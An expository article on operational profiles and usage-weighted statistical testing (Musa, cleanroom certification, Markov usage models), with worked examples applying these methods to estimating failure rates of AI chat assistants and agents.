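# Operational Profiles and Usage-Based Testing as a Way to Sample the Conditions AI Models Meet in Deployment

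## What an operational profile is and why testers weight tests by use

An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs or conditions that a system meets in use. Software engineers draw test cases from it at random, so each use appears in the tests about as often as it does in practice. This method, called usage testing, statistical testing or operational testing, lets them estimate how often the system will fail after release. Musa (1993), working at AT&T Bell Laboratories, defined the profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used" and gave a procedure for building one in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*.

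The reason for weighting tests by use becomes clear when two groups of people share a program. Suppose novelists and accountants both use a word processor with three operations, each with its own chance of failing. The figures in this example are invented.

| Operation | Chance of failure per use | Novelists' share of use | Accountants' share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 70% |
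| Printing | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 20% |
| Importing a spreadsheet | 1 in 50 | 0.1% | 10% |
| **Failures per 10,000 uses** | | **1.6** | **22.7** |

Each row is a stratum, a category of use with its own share of the traffic and its own failure rate. The bottom line is the sum of each share multiplied by its failure rate. For the novelists that is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.049 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.000164. For the accountants it is 0.00227, about fourteen times as much, even though the code is identical. The word processor's overall failure rate therefore can't be stated without specifying who is using it.

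Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, observed that a program with known errors can still be reliable for a user whose requests never reach the defective parts. Operating systems are a standard example. Their operational profiles differ dramatically from one user to another, and so does the reliability each user perceives, according to *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency.

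### Failure, reliability and the failure rate in use

Lyu, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering*, defines a failure as the event in which the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. A fault, or bug, is the cause of a failure. One fault may produce thousands of failures, or none if no user triggers it. Someone or something must also decide whether an output counts as a failure. Software engineers call this judge an oracle. For AI models the usual word is grader, a model or rule that decides whether a response counts as a given kind of misbehavior.

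Reliability is the probability that software runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. If failures are independent, a novelist in the example has an 85% chance of getting through 1,000 operations without one, and an accountant has a 10% chance. The period can be a length of time or a number of uses. A control system that runs continuously has a failure rate per hour, while a safety system that acts only when something goes wrong has a probability of failure per use, or "on demand". Regulators of civil airliners ask that flight-control software have a probability of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion per hour, and some nuclear protection systems must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000 (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000, *Software Reliability and Dependability*).

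For a system that handles separate requests, the failure rate in use is

failure rate in use = Σ p(x) · q(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x, p(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile and q(x) is the probability that the system fails on x. In ordinary software q(x) is usually 0 or 1, because a program that fails once on some input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs it. A newcomer might then wonder what probability is doing here at all. Littlewood and Strigini's reply is that engineers know neither which inputs will arrive next nor which of the untried ones lead to failure. The randomness lies in the use of the program, and the profile describes it.

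### Looking for faults and estimating a rate

Testers have two aims that are easy to confuse, which Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) call debug testing and operational testing in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults and so favors extreme values, heavy loads and odd combinations of inputs. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in service and observes any failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two to driving practice and the driving test. An instructor makes the learner repeat the maneuvers that go badly, while an examiner checks how the learner drives in conditions that resemble an ordinary road.

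The number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Strigini and Littlewood define the size of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a randomly drawn input. Size depends on the operational profile, so the spreadsheet fault in the example is a hundred times larger for accountants than for novelists. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Usage testing finds each fault with a probability proportional to its size, and Strigini and Littlewood argue that no other kind of testing does so.

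Frankl and colleagues mathematically compared usage testing and debug testing as ways to improve a program, measuring its reliability after the tester has repaired every failure found. Neither was better in general. Debug testing does better when the tester guesses well about where the large faults lie, but it wastes effort when the guesses lead to trivial ones. Only usage testing, however, gives a defensible figure for the reliability of the result.

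Suppose a tester of the word processor tries each operation equally often, so that the difficult import function gets proper attention. The expected failure rate is about 70 per 10,000, three times the accountants' rate and 43 times the novelists'. The tester's rate can also fall while some users' rate rises. Suppose a new release halves the failures in importing but raises failures in editing from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The tester's failure rate falls from 70 to 38 per 10,000 and the accountants' from 22.7 to 15.5, but the novelists' more than triples, from 1.6 to 5.3.

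Benchmarks for AI models have the same property. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. By Zhao's account, the model scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier set and the rest resembled the harder one, the model would answer 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would answer 59% correctly. Neither test score, nor the average of the two, is a reliable estimate of the accuracy a particular user would see.

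Safety tests often depart from ordinary use on purpose. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the safety document published with the model), OpenAI describes a test set built around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a deployed model. Such a set is useful for tracking progress, and an older, easier set no longer served that purpose because models were scoring close to the maximum. But the pass rate depends on how hard the developer chose to make the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for "challenging" and "representative" prompts.

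OpenAI researchers have also found that challenging prompts predicted misbehavior in production poorly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they had unreleased models generate the next response in recorded production conversations and counted misbehavior, a method they call deployment simulation. Their online summary gives results for GPT-5.4, restricted to kinds of misbehavior whose rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation was right in 92% of cases about whether the rate would rise or fall. Forecasts based on challenging prompts were right in only 54%, which is little better than chance.

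### What counts as an input to an AI model

To draw inputs in proportion to use, testers must first decide what counts as one input. For ordinary software, Strigini and Littlewood say an input should include everything inside or outside the computer that affects the result, so that the same input always produces the same output. For a vending machine, that means the buyer's choice and the coins, in order. For a program with memory, Frankl and colleagues treat the whole sequence of entries since the last reset as a single input.

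Apply that rule to an AI model and a typed message turns out to be a small part of the input. A programmer who writes "fix the failing test" may be asking for a one-line change or a week's work, depending on the files in the project. What the model does with the request depends on at least the following:

- the user's message, including its wording, language and format;
- the conversation so far, both the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies;
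- the system instructions, a text that the company deploying the model places ahead of the conversation;
- documents that the user has attached or that a search has retrieved;
- the tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a command line, with their permissions and their current state.

A profile for an AI model has to cover the conditions the model meets in deployment. System instructions belong in the profile when they vary from use to use, as they do for a developer whose model serves thousands of companies, each with its own instructions. When they are fixed, as they are for a company that runs one customer-support assistant, they are part of the product under test.

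The OpenAI researchers use a prefix as input, meaning a recorded conversation up to and including a chosen user message. A prefix captures the first two items on the list well but may not reproduce the last. When a model acts through tools, its behavior depends on file systems, network services and connected accounts that may have changed since the recording. The researchers call this their hardest case.

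Testers must also decide how much activity counts as one use. Zhao suggests that a single prompt and response may be enough for a narrow service, while resolving a billing dispute can take several turns and should count as one use. For systems in which several AI agents share a job, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) counts one complete input to the whole workflow as one use. The choice changes the failure rate. A model that fails in one response out of 1,000 fails at least once in about 2% of twenty-response conversations, if the failures are independent. Failures often aren't independent, because an early mistake stays in the conversation and affects later responses.

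Even with all these conditions written down, an AI model can respond differently to the same input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the service usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so two runs can diverge after a few words. Other differences come from conditions that nobody recorded, which in an AI service may include a changed search result, a different filter or a new version of the model under the same name. Strigini and Littlewood observed that ordinary programs also seem erratic when their behavior depends on something unobserved, such as the load on the computer.

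A model can also respond differently to two wordings of the same request, which is easy to mistake for randomness because the wordings mean the same thing to a person. Zhao cites work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who changed only the format of prompts, not their meaning, and saw the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B shift by as much as 76 percentage points. A profile that counts "requests to summarize a contract" as one item therefore hides differences that affect whether the model fails, unless the test cases vary in wording as real requests do.

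An AI model's probability of failing on a given prompt, q(x), can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a prompt that elicits a harmful answer once in 200 tries will usually pass a single test. If the tester draws prompts at random from the profile and generates one response to each, the expected share of failures still equals the failure rate in use, Σ p(x) · q(x), because responses vary at random in the same way in testing as in use.

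### Three questions about AI models

Whether usage-based testing works for AI models depends on three things, and the first is whether anyone can know the operational profile. For a replacement product, Strigini and Littlewood recommend recording how people use its predecessor, and AI developers have enormous numbers of these records. But the records are private conversations, and Zhao notes that they may include little data on small but important groups of users.

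A profile must also stay stable long enough to be useful. Software that controls a well-understood machine meets much the same conditions year after year. Strigini and Littlewood contrast it with business software, which prompts people to invent uses its designers did not foresee. A general-purpose AI model invites such invention more than most software does, and each new model can do things the last one could not.

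Weighting tests by frequency of use can miss what matters for safety. Frankl and colleagues measure a bug's importance only by how much it adds to the failure rate, and point out that the consequences of failures can differ greatly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its common failures are harmless and a rare one is catastrophic. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations adds almost nothing to the failure rate, and a random sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing it. Attackers make this problem worse because they choose inputs to cause failure and have no reason to follow the profile. Developers therefore also pay people to attack their models, a practice known as red-teaming.

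## How software engineers build an operational profile

Musa's 1993 procedure begins with the organizations that buy a product and ends with individual operations that a tester can run. Each of its five steps produces a more detailed profile than the one before. Jeff Tian's 2005 textbook *Software Quality Engineering* illustrates the early steps with a database product for large organizations.

### From customers to operations

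The customer profile lists the kinds of organization that acquire the software, with a weight for each. In Tian's example, corporations have a weight of 0.5, governments 0.4, and educational and other organizations 0.05 each.

The user profile covers the people who operate the software, who are often not the people who bought it. Engineers estimate the mix of users within each type of customer, then combine the mixes using the customer weights.

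| User type | Corporate (0.5) | Government (0.4) | Education (0.05) | Other (0.05) | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Application programmers | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.104 |
| Outside contractors | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Database administrators | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is a weighted sum. For end users it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.84. The weights have to measure use rather than the number of customers. If governments were 40% of customers but each ran ten times as many queries as any other customer, they would account for 87% of use.

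Engineers next build the system-mode profile. A system mode is a set of functions that people commonly use together. A database, for instance, has an everyday mode and a maintenance mode, and only the maintenance mode includes backups. Other examples in Tian's slides for *Software Quality Engineering* are business use, personal use and system administration.

The functional profile divides each mode into functions, the high-level tasks that the requirements describe. Engineers can list the functions before any code exists, using the requirements, a prototype or the manual of an earlier release. The operational profile then divides each function into operations, the tasks as the finished system carries them out. One function usually becomes several operations.

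Engineers calculate how often an operation occurs by multiplying the proportions at each level of the profile. To continue Tian's example with invented figures, suppose that database administrators do 30% of their work in maintenance mode and that 10% of that work is restoring backups. One restoration in five covers the whole database, and the rest recover a single table. Since administrators account for 2% of use, their full restorations make up 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 of all use, or 12 uses in 100,000. If other users also restore whole databases, engineers add those uses to the total.

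A product whose customers all use it in much the same way doesn't need every step, because a single profile is enough. When groups of customers differ fundamentally, like the novelists and accountants who used the same word processor, Tian recommends a profile for each group, plus a combined profile where an overall picture is useful.

### Where the numbers come from

Engineers get the most accurate data by measuring how customers use the software, but this is expensive, and a new product has no customers yet. They can instead measure a similar product or an earlier release and adjust the figures by judgment. Customers may also refuse to share records that contain sensitive business information. IBM avoided this problem by inviting some customers to run their own applications on new software before its release. However, this method produces profiles late in development, and the customers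 who accept may not be typical.

Surveys cost less than measurement and can reach likely customers before the product exists, but their accuracy depends on how well respondents know the product. Expert opinion is the cheapest and least accurate source, so Tian treats it as a rough starting point for engineers to check later against surveys and measurements.

Musa thought engineers worried too much about finding usage data. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (StickyMinds), he pointed out that the data often already exist on the business side. Managers usually require a business case before they approve a new product, and it has to estimate how much customers will use each function. Where no data exist, Williams and Musa (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, suggest grouping the rare operations and giving each the same probability. They also suggest building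 a usage recorder into the software so that the next release can have a measured profile.

### The Fone Follower example

Musa's standard example is Fone Follower, a service that forwards a subscriber's calls to the numbers the subscriber has entered for that time. An unanswered voice call goes to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. Musa adapted the example from an AT&T project and changed some details to protect company data. The figures vary a little between his publications, and those below come from the tutorial by Williams and Musa, which also divides 500 test cases among the operations.

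| Operation | Share of operations | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.21 | 105 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.19 | 95 |
| Fax call | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered after page | 0.13 | 65 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.10 | 50 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered after page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Entering forwarding numbers | 0.09 | 45 |
| Auditing part of the phone-number database | 0.009 | 5 |
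| Adding a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Deleting a subscriber | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Recovering from a hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0 |

Staff time limits the number of test cases. In the example, the staff have 1,800 hours and need three hours per case, so they can prepare 600, 500 of them for the basic version of the product. The engineers multiply each share by 500 and round, so fax calls get 0.17 × 500, or 85.

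For this example Musa used a shorter procedure, which he published in 1998 for products with fewer kinds of user. Engineers first identify everyone and everything that can start an operation. For Fone Follower, these are subscribers, administrators, the telephone network and the system itself. Engineers list the operations each one starts, merge the lists, and divide each operation's hourly rate by the total rate. Including every source matters here because incoming calls from the network make up 90% of the operations. A list of what subscribers do for themselves would contain little besides entering forwarding numbers, which is 9%.

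The voice-call rows also show why engineers can't always estimate the probability of each choice separately and multiply them. Voice calls are 73% of operations. Of these calls, 58% are for subscribers with pagers, and 55% are answered without a page. If the two were independent, calls that pager owners answer without a page would make up 0.73 × 0.58 × 0.55, or 23% of operations. The figure in the table is 19%, because pager owners answer only 45% of their calls without a page, compared with 68% for other subscribers. Tian describes a tree-shaped profile that avoids this error by giving each branch its own probabilities for what comes next. Markov usage models apply a similar idea to longer sequences of actions.

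### How finely to divide use

A profile can be too detailed to use. Tian grouped 26 days of requests to his engineering school's website by file type. The site had more than 11,000 pages, but the requests fell into only about a hundred types, and 13 of those accounted for almost 99% of the 763,021 requests. A separate entry for every page would have made the profile unwieldy and the tests repetitive.

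The grouping also determines what the profile measures. Browsers request the images on a page automatically, so GIF images received 57% of the requests to the school's website even though few visitors came to look at them. The profile therefore describes the load on the server well but reflects poorly what visitors came to do.

For ordinary software, Williams and Musa suggest counting two operations as separate if they differ by more than 100 lines of code, since tests of the two are then likely to reveal different faults. Products typically have between 20 and several hundred operations.

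Musa's testers weight operations by use, but not the inputs within an operation. They sort those inputs into classes that the software handles differently and choose among the classes with equal probability. For a fax call, one such class is a forwarding number in the local calling area. If there are three classes, for local, long-distance and international numbers, only a third of the test cases will be local, even if nine in ten real faxes go to local numbers. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but if international faxes fail more often, the tests will overstate the failure rate of fax calls. Testers who want an accurate rate have to weight the classes by use or divide the operation further.

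### Operations too rare to receive a test

Three operations in the Fone Follower table get no test cases. Adding a subscriber, for example, has a share of 0.0005, which works out to a quarter of a case. Tian notes that engineers with a long list of operations can leave out of the profile any operation rarer than a set threshold. They can also start testing with a high threshold and lower it as time allows. Williams and Musa instead give every operation at least one case, unless it is both very rare and unimportant. If this makes the total too large, they scale the other allocations down or combine operations. Musa also adds cases for critical operations, where a failure would be very costly or dangerous.

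If one test case in 500 covers hardware recovery, that operation's share of the cases is about 2,000 times its share of use. This need not distort the estimated failure rate, because testers prepare cases and run them in separate steps. In what Musa calls feature testing, they run every new case once, on its own. In load testing, they run cases together and at random times, choose operations according to the operational profile, and can reuse cases. The hardware recovery case then runs about once in a million operations. A tester who calculated the failure rate from the feature tests alone would have to weight each operation's result by its share of use.

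Dividing effort in proportion to use is also not the best way to remove faults, as an example in the tutorial shows. Williams and Musa imagine operation A, with 90% of the use, and operation B, with 10%. Each has ten faults, and the team has ten hours to fix them at one fault per hour. If the team splits the time equally, the remaining faults, weighted by use, come to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. Splitting the time by use leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and spending all ten hours on operation A leaves 0.1 × 10 = 1. Proportional allocation does better than an equal split here, but it is still mainly useful for estimating a failure rate.

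### What engineers do in practice

*Software testing with an operational profile* (2014), a survey by Smidts and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys*, classifies profiles by their structure, the part of the software they cover, and when and how engineers develop them. It also identifies many open research questions about how to define and build them.

Data on how often engineers measure a profile rather than guess it are scarce, but Musa's advice to companies gives some idea of what he considered normal. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) describes five levels of practice. At level 1, testers divide their effort equally among functions, apart from critical ones. At levels 2 to 4 they use an estimated profile, and they build it from field data only at level 5. Musa also cited a 1997 survey in which half of Microsoft's software development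 groups used software reliability engineering, the wider practice that includes operational profiles. That figure does not separate measured profiles from estimated ones.

Tian's textbook describes in detail a 1997 profile by Chruscielski and Tian. It covered Lockheed Martin software that prepares mission data for tactical aircraft. The team interviewed the product manager and spent two weeks consulting engineers on a questionnaire, then sent it to users by email and fax. They expected 30 to 50 replies and received 12, which they considered representative of the user groups. They sorted the functions into four bands of use, from high to low, which was sensible given so few replies. The developers had thought that the "Hot Keys" function mattered little to customers and that few people needed the help function, but the survey showed that users relied on both more than expected.

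The team also combined importance with frequency of use in its weights. Air Force pilots accounted for only 5% of use, but they were the main customers under the contract, so the team gave them a weight of 45%. Such a profile can help decide where to direct effort. But if testers drew random tests from it, failures that affect pilots would count nine times as much as they should in the estimated failure rate.

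A profile can also be wrong by accident. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports how Bell Labs used an operational profile to test a large industrial system. The system's reliability in beta testing, when selected customers try the software before release, differed from what the researchers expected, and they attributed the gap to differences in the operational profile.

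Building a profile takes a modest amount of effort. According to AT&T data cited by Tian, it takes about one person-month for an average product, which ten developers finish in 18 months, so the profile accounts for about 0.6% of the development effort. Williams and Musa's estimate is similar, at half an hour per operation, or 150 hours for a product with 300 operations. Musa also reported that AT&T saved 56% of the cost of system testing, or 11.5% of the total cost of a project. Musa was the method's leading advocate and later taught courses in it, so the reported savings deserve more caution than the effort estimates.

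### Trying the five steps on a chatbot

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot for the public and also sells access to businesses can easily build a customer profile. It already records how much traffic comes from free accounts, subscribers and business customers, so it can weight each group by use.

The user profile is harder to build because a personal account usually comes without a job title, and one person can belong to several user types in a day, asking about a drug dose at work and a recipe at home. When an airline builds a customer-service assistant on the model, the model's developer may know only what travelers type. Surveys can fill some of these gaps.

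The concept of system modes applies well to AI models. Voice conversation, web search and programming with access to the user's files each give the model different tools, and the company can tell from its records which mode was in use.

For a general-purpose chatbot, the procedure breaks down at the functional profile. In course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, the list of operations comes from the use cases, which describe what users will do with the software. The designers of a general-purpose chatbot have no such list. Mass-market software has a milder form of this problem. Profiles for such products are harder to work out, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, which use the example of how accountants and college students would differ in their use of a spreadsheet. But a spreadsheet has a fixed set of commands that engineers can count. The 100-line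 rule for separating operations doesn't help with a chatbot either, because the same code and model handle a request for a poem and a request to explain a contract. By that rule, a chatbot that only answers messages has a single operation with a probability of 1.

The company can create categories afterward by sorting recorded conversations by topic or task, although each category's share will depend on how the company defines the categories. Musa's testers needed a list of operations because they had to write their test cases by hand, but a company with recorded conversations can sample them directly without categories, as the OpenAI researchers do in deployment simulation. Each kind of request will then appear in the tests about as often as it does in use, even if no one has named it.

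Recorded conversations don't include the requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them. When Fone Follower's engineers planned a new feature, they could read about it in the requirements and look for an estimate of its use in the business case. A chatbot company has neither requirements nor a business case for uses that its customers haven't invented yet.

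## Cleanroom testing and Markov models of use

Musa's testers used a profile to plan their work and estimate a failure rate. In cleanroom engineering, which Harlan Mills developed at IBM, finished software is certified based on the results of random usage tests. *Zero-Defect Software* (Mills, 1993) divides the work among three teams. The specification team writes a formal description of what the software must do and how people will use it, and splits the system into increments that a user could run. The development team writes the code for each increment and shows by mathematical argument that every part computes the function in the specification, but doesn't compile or test the code. The certification team compiles it, runs test cases drawn at random from the description of use, and returns any failures to the developers.

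Mills banned debugging by developers because it does harm as well as good, citing Edward Adams's data that at least 15% of repairs introduce a new fault. Programmers found the ban hard to imagine, and Mills compares them to early typists, who doubted that anyone could type without looking at the keys. *Statistical Usage Testing at Different Levels of Testing* (Kaur, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) proposes relaxing the ban so that developers can test small units of code, because errors cost less to fix early.

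Certifiers find errors in verified code. In a flight-control program of more than 30,000 lines, they asked for 76 corrections, or fewer than 2.5 per thousand lines, although nobody had run the code before. The first of the three increments needed 27 corrections when first tested, one more when the second increment was added, and two more when the third was added.

### What the certificate states

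Mills allows a certificate only if the test cases are characteristic of actual use and none of them fails. After a failure, the developers repair the code and the certifiers start again, ignoring all earlier results, because the repair may have introduced new faults. A failure after release also voids the certificate.

Mills called this certifying correctness, but he acknowledged that the process will always succeed with correct software and may succeed for some time with incorrect software. The certificate therefore shows only that one version of the program handled a random sample of uses, drawn from a stated profile, without failing. Banks, Dashiell and colleagues (1998), in *Software Testing by Statistical Methods*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise limit any confidence in a program's reliability to the usage pattern behind the tests. A certificate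 based on the novelists' use of the word processor would be of little use to the accountants. Kaur and colleagues describe the aim as certifying a level of reliability set in advance, which allows for some remaining faults.

Mills also wanted tests to reflect how critical each use is. His certifiers sort uses into strata, and an essential case can form a stratum of its own, which they always test. As with Musa's extra cases for critical operations, they must reweight the results before calculating a failure rate.

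The third team's work applies to AI models if the certificate sets a target failure rate instead of requiring zero failures, since a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations would eventually lose a zero-failure certificate. The rule about discarding earlier results also applies, because further training to correct one response can change the model's responses to other messages. The first two teams' work has no real counterpart, because nobody can write a formal specification of a good answer to every possible message, or prove that a neural network meets it.

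### Use as a sequence of states

To draw random tests of interactive software, the certifiers need to know more than how often each input occurs, because a user's next action depends on what has just happened. *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Whittaker and Thomason, 1994) describes use with a Markov usage model, in which transitions join the states of the software and the probability of each transition depends only on the current state.

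Their example is a menu with five items: select a project, enter data, analyze data, print a report and exit. The arrow keys move the cursor and Enter chooses an item, but the three middle items do nothing until the user has selected a project. The effect of pressing Enter therefore depends on where the cursor is and whether a project is selected. Five cursor positions and two project conditions give the menu ten states, and the four other screens, a start and an end bring the total to 16.

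Each transition has an input, such as the down arrow, and a probability. As with Musa's profiles, testers can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs in records of an earlier version. When no such data exist, Whittaker and Thomason give every exit from a state the same probability. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, also recommend this neutral choice over a guess.

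A computer generates a test by following the model from start to end, choosing each exit at random according to its probability. The inputs along the path form one test case, which represents one complete use of the program. Because the model is a Markov chain, testers can calculate properties of the tests before running any. In the menu example, a session has 20.1 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. At five seconds per input, Whittaker and Thomason estimate that testers need 21 minutes to reach every state and 63 minutes to use every transition.

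Poore and Trammell show such figures to customers to check the model. If the model implies that half of all sessions print a report and the customers know that few do, the model is wrong. Poore and Trammell report that surprises are fairly common, such as heavy use of parts of a system that seemed unimportant.

Engineers still use the method. *Automated Statistical Testing and Certification of a Reliable Model-Coupling Server* (2025) applies it to software for scientific computing and calculates the software's single-use reliability, the probability that a randomly chosen use succeeds.

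### A chat assistant as a Markov chain

Suppose a chat assistant has two states besides the start and end of a session. In Ask, the user sends a message and the assistant answers from its own knowledge. In Tool, the assistant uses a tool such as web search. The probabilities below are invented.

| Current state | Next: Ask | Next: Tool | Next: End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
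| Tool | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Let *a* be the expected number of visits to Ask in a session and *t* the expected number of visits to Tool. Every session enters Ask once from the start. It enters Ask again after 40% of the visits to Ask and after 90% of the visits to Tool. It enters Tool only after 20% of the visits to Ask. Therefore

a = 1 + 0.4a + 0.9t

t = 0.2a

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 1 + 0.58a, so a = 1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.38 and t ≈ 0.48. Whittaker and Thomason's general formula likewise finds the expected visits to a state by multiplying the expected visits to each state that leads to it by the probability of that transition, summing the products, and adding one if the session begins there.

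The share of sessions that use a tool needs a different calculation, because some sessions use a tool more than once. Let *y* be the probability that a session now in Ask ever reaches Tool. The session goes to Tool next with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.4 it returns to Ask, where its chance of reaching Tool is again *y*. So y = 0.2 + 0.4y, which gives y = 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Sessions that use a tool visit Tool 1.43 times on average.

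The chain also gives an operational profile, in which Ask accounts for five sixths of the steps and Tool for one sixth. If a step in Ask fails once in 1,000 times and a step in Tool once in 100, a session has on average 2.38 × 0.001 + 0.48 × 0.01 failures, or about 0.007. Two thirds of these failures occur in Tool. The rarest transition, from Tool to End, occurs in one session out of 21.

### When to stop testing

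Whittaker and Thomason record the test results in a second chain. It begins as a copy of the usage model with a count of zero on every transition, and each test adds one to the count of every transition it passes through. When the program fails, the testers insert a new state at that point. The new state leads to the end if the failure ended the session, and otherwise to whatever came next. After a repair, the testers reset the counts so the chain describes only the current version. They can also keep a separate chain without resetting it, to study how quickly the project finds faults.

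Dividing each count by the total number of exits from its state turns the counts into probabilities. The testers then measure how far the second chain is from the usage model:

D = Σ π(i) · p(i,j) · log₂[p(i,j) / p̂(i,j)]

The sum covers every transition from a state i to a state j in the usage model. Here π(i) is the long-run share of steps spent in state i, p(i,j) is the transition's probability in the usage model, and p̂(i,j) is its share in the tests. D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it is undefined until the tests have used every transition at least once. Testers stop when D has fallen below a chosen threshold and has changed little for a long period.

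Suppose testers run 102 sessions of the chat assistant. Of 240 visits to Ask, 100 lead back to Ask, 40 lead to Tool and 100 end the session. Of the 40 visits to Tool, 38 lead to Ask and two end the session. D is then 0.0056. If one of those 38 visits to Tool had instead produced a failure, after which the session continued, D would be 0.0090, and the testers would need more failure-free sessions to bring it down again. When Whittaker and Thomason tested a graphical interface, D likewise rose after each failure and began to fall only after several successful sessions.

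The rule shows whether the tests resemble the usage model, not whether the program is reliable. D would be just as small if the model's probabilities were wrong. In a chain as simple as the chat example, D can also settle after a few hundred sessions, far too few to detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. Whittaker and Thomason offer their analysis as a supplement to other reliability models. They also use the second chain to calculate the probability that a session contains no failure, but warn that this figure becomes credible only as D becomes small.

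### How well a chain describes AI conversations

A conversation with an AI model has two participants, and the probability of a whole conversation has a factor for each of them at every turn. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, a paper from Google Research, write it as

P(conversation) = Π P(user's message | history) · P(reply | history, message)

where the product runs over the turns and the history is everything said so far. A Markov usage model replaces the history with the current state and folds the model's replies into the transition probabilities. Conversations strain both simplifications.

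The chat example shows how much of a session's history a state can leave out. The probabilities in the table match logs of 21 sessions with 50 visits to Ask and ten to Tool. The chain implies that seven of those sessions used a tool, but the counts would be the same if two sessions used a tool five times each and the other 19 never did. In that case, the share of sessions with tools is more than three times as high in the chain as in the logs, and the chain generates a session with five or more visits to Tool only once in about 370. A fault that appears after several tool steps, perhaps because the results fill the model's working context, would almost never come up in the tests.

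Poore and Trammell's remedy is to split states until each one contains the relevant history. Ask could become "Ask before any tool use" and "Ask after tool use". But the number of states grows quickly. With 100 kinds of request, a model whose states record the current request and the two before it needs a million states, each with up to 100 exits. Most of those exits would never occur in the logs, and D would be undefined if the tests had missed even one exit with a positive probability.

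Testers can at least check whether one step of memory is enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a method that groups the steps of an AI agent, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, into states and fits a Markov chain to them. The method accepts the chain only if it passes two tests. One compares how long successful runs take in the model and in the data. The other checks whether a chain that remembers two steps fits better, after a penalty for its extra complexity. On 15 artificial data sets in which behavior depended on two steps, the first test rejected none of the one-step chains and the second rejected all of them. A chain can therefore reproduce how long runs take and still get the order of steps wrong.

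On seven further sets of artificial traces, the method predicted the share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps to within 5.3 percentage points. True Markov chains generated those traces, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. The paper does not claim that real agents behave this way. Its chain also describes the agent's steps and, like Cheung's 1980 model of control passing between program modules, does not describe what users will ask for.

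Chains with few states can work for narrow questions about a model's behavior. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tracks how models' answers to math questions changed over repeated turns. Its chain's estimate of accuracy at the tenth turn was within 0.38% of the true value for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that a model's response is generally more likely to show a given behavior if its previous response did. Two states are enough to represent this carryover. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) adds an unobserved condition, such as a conversation that has gone off course, and infers it from the sequence of successes and failures.

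### What counts as a state

Whittaker and Thomason could list the states of their menu by looking at the screen, but a conversation has no such list of states, just as a general-purpose chatbot has no list of operations.

Researchers who build chains from chat logs therefore create the states themselves. *A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems* (2025) groups similar utterances into clusters, uses a language model to name the intent of each cluster, and counts transitions between clusters. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) applies a similar idea to users' first sessions on a live AI platform. It measures how often consecutive messages have the same intent and how varied the changes of intent are. Because it uses the transitions only to summarize what happened, it does not have to assume that a user's next message depends only on the current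 intent.

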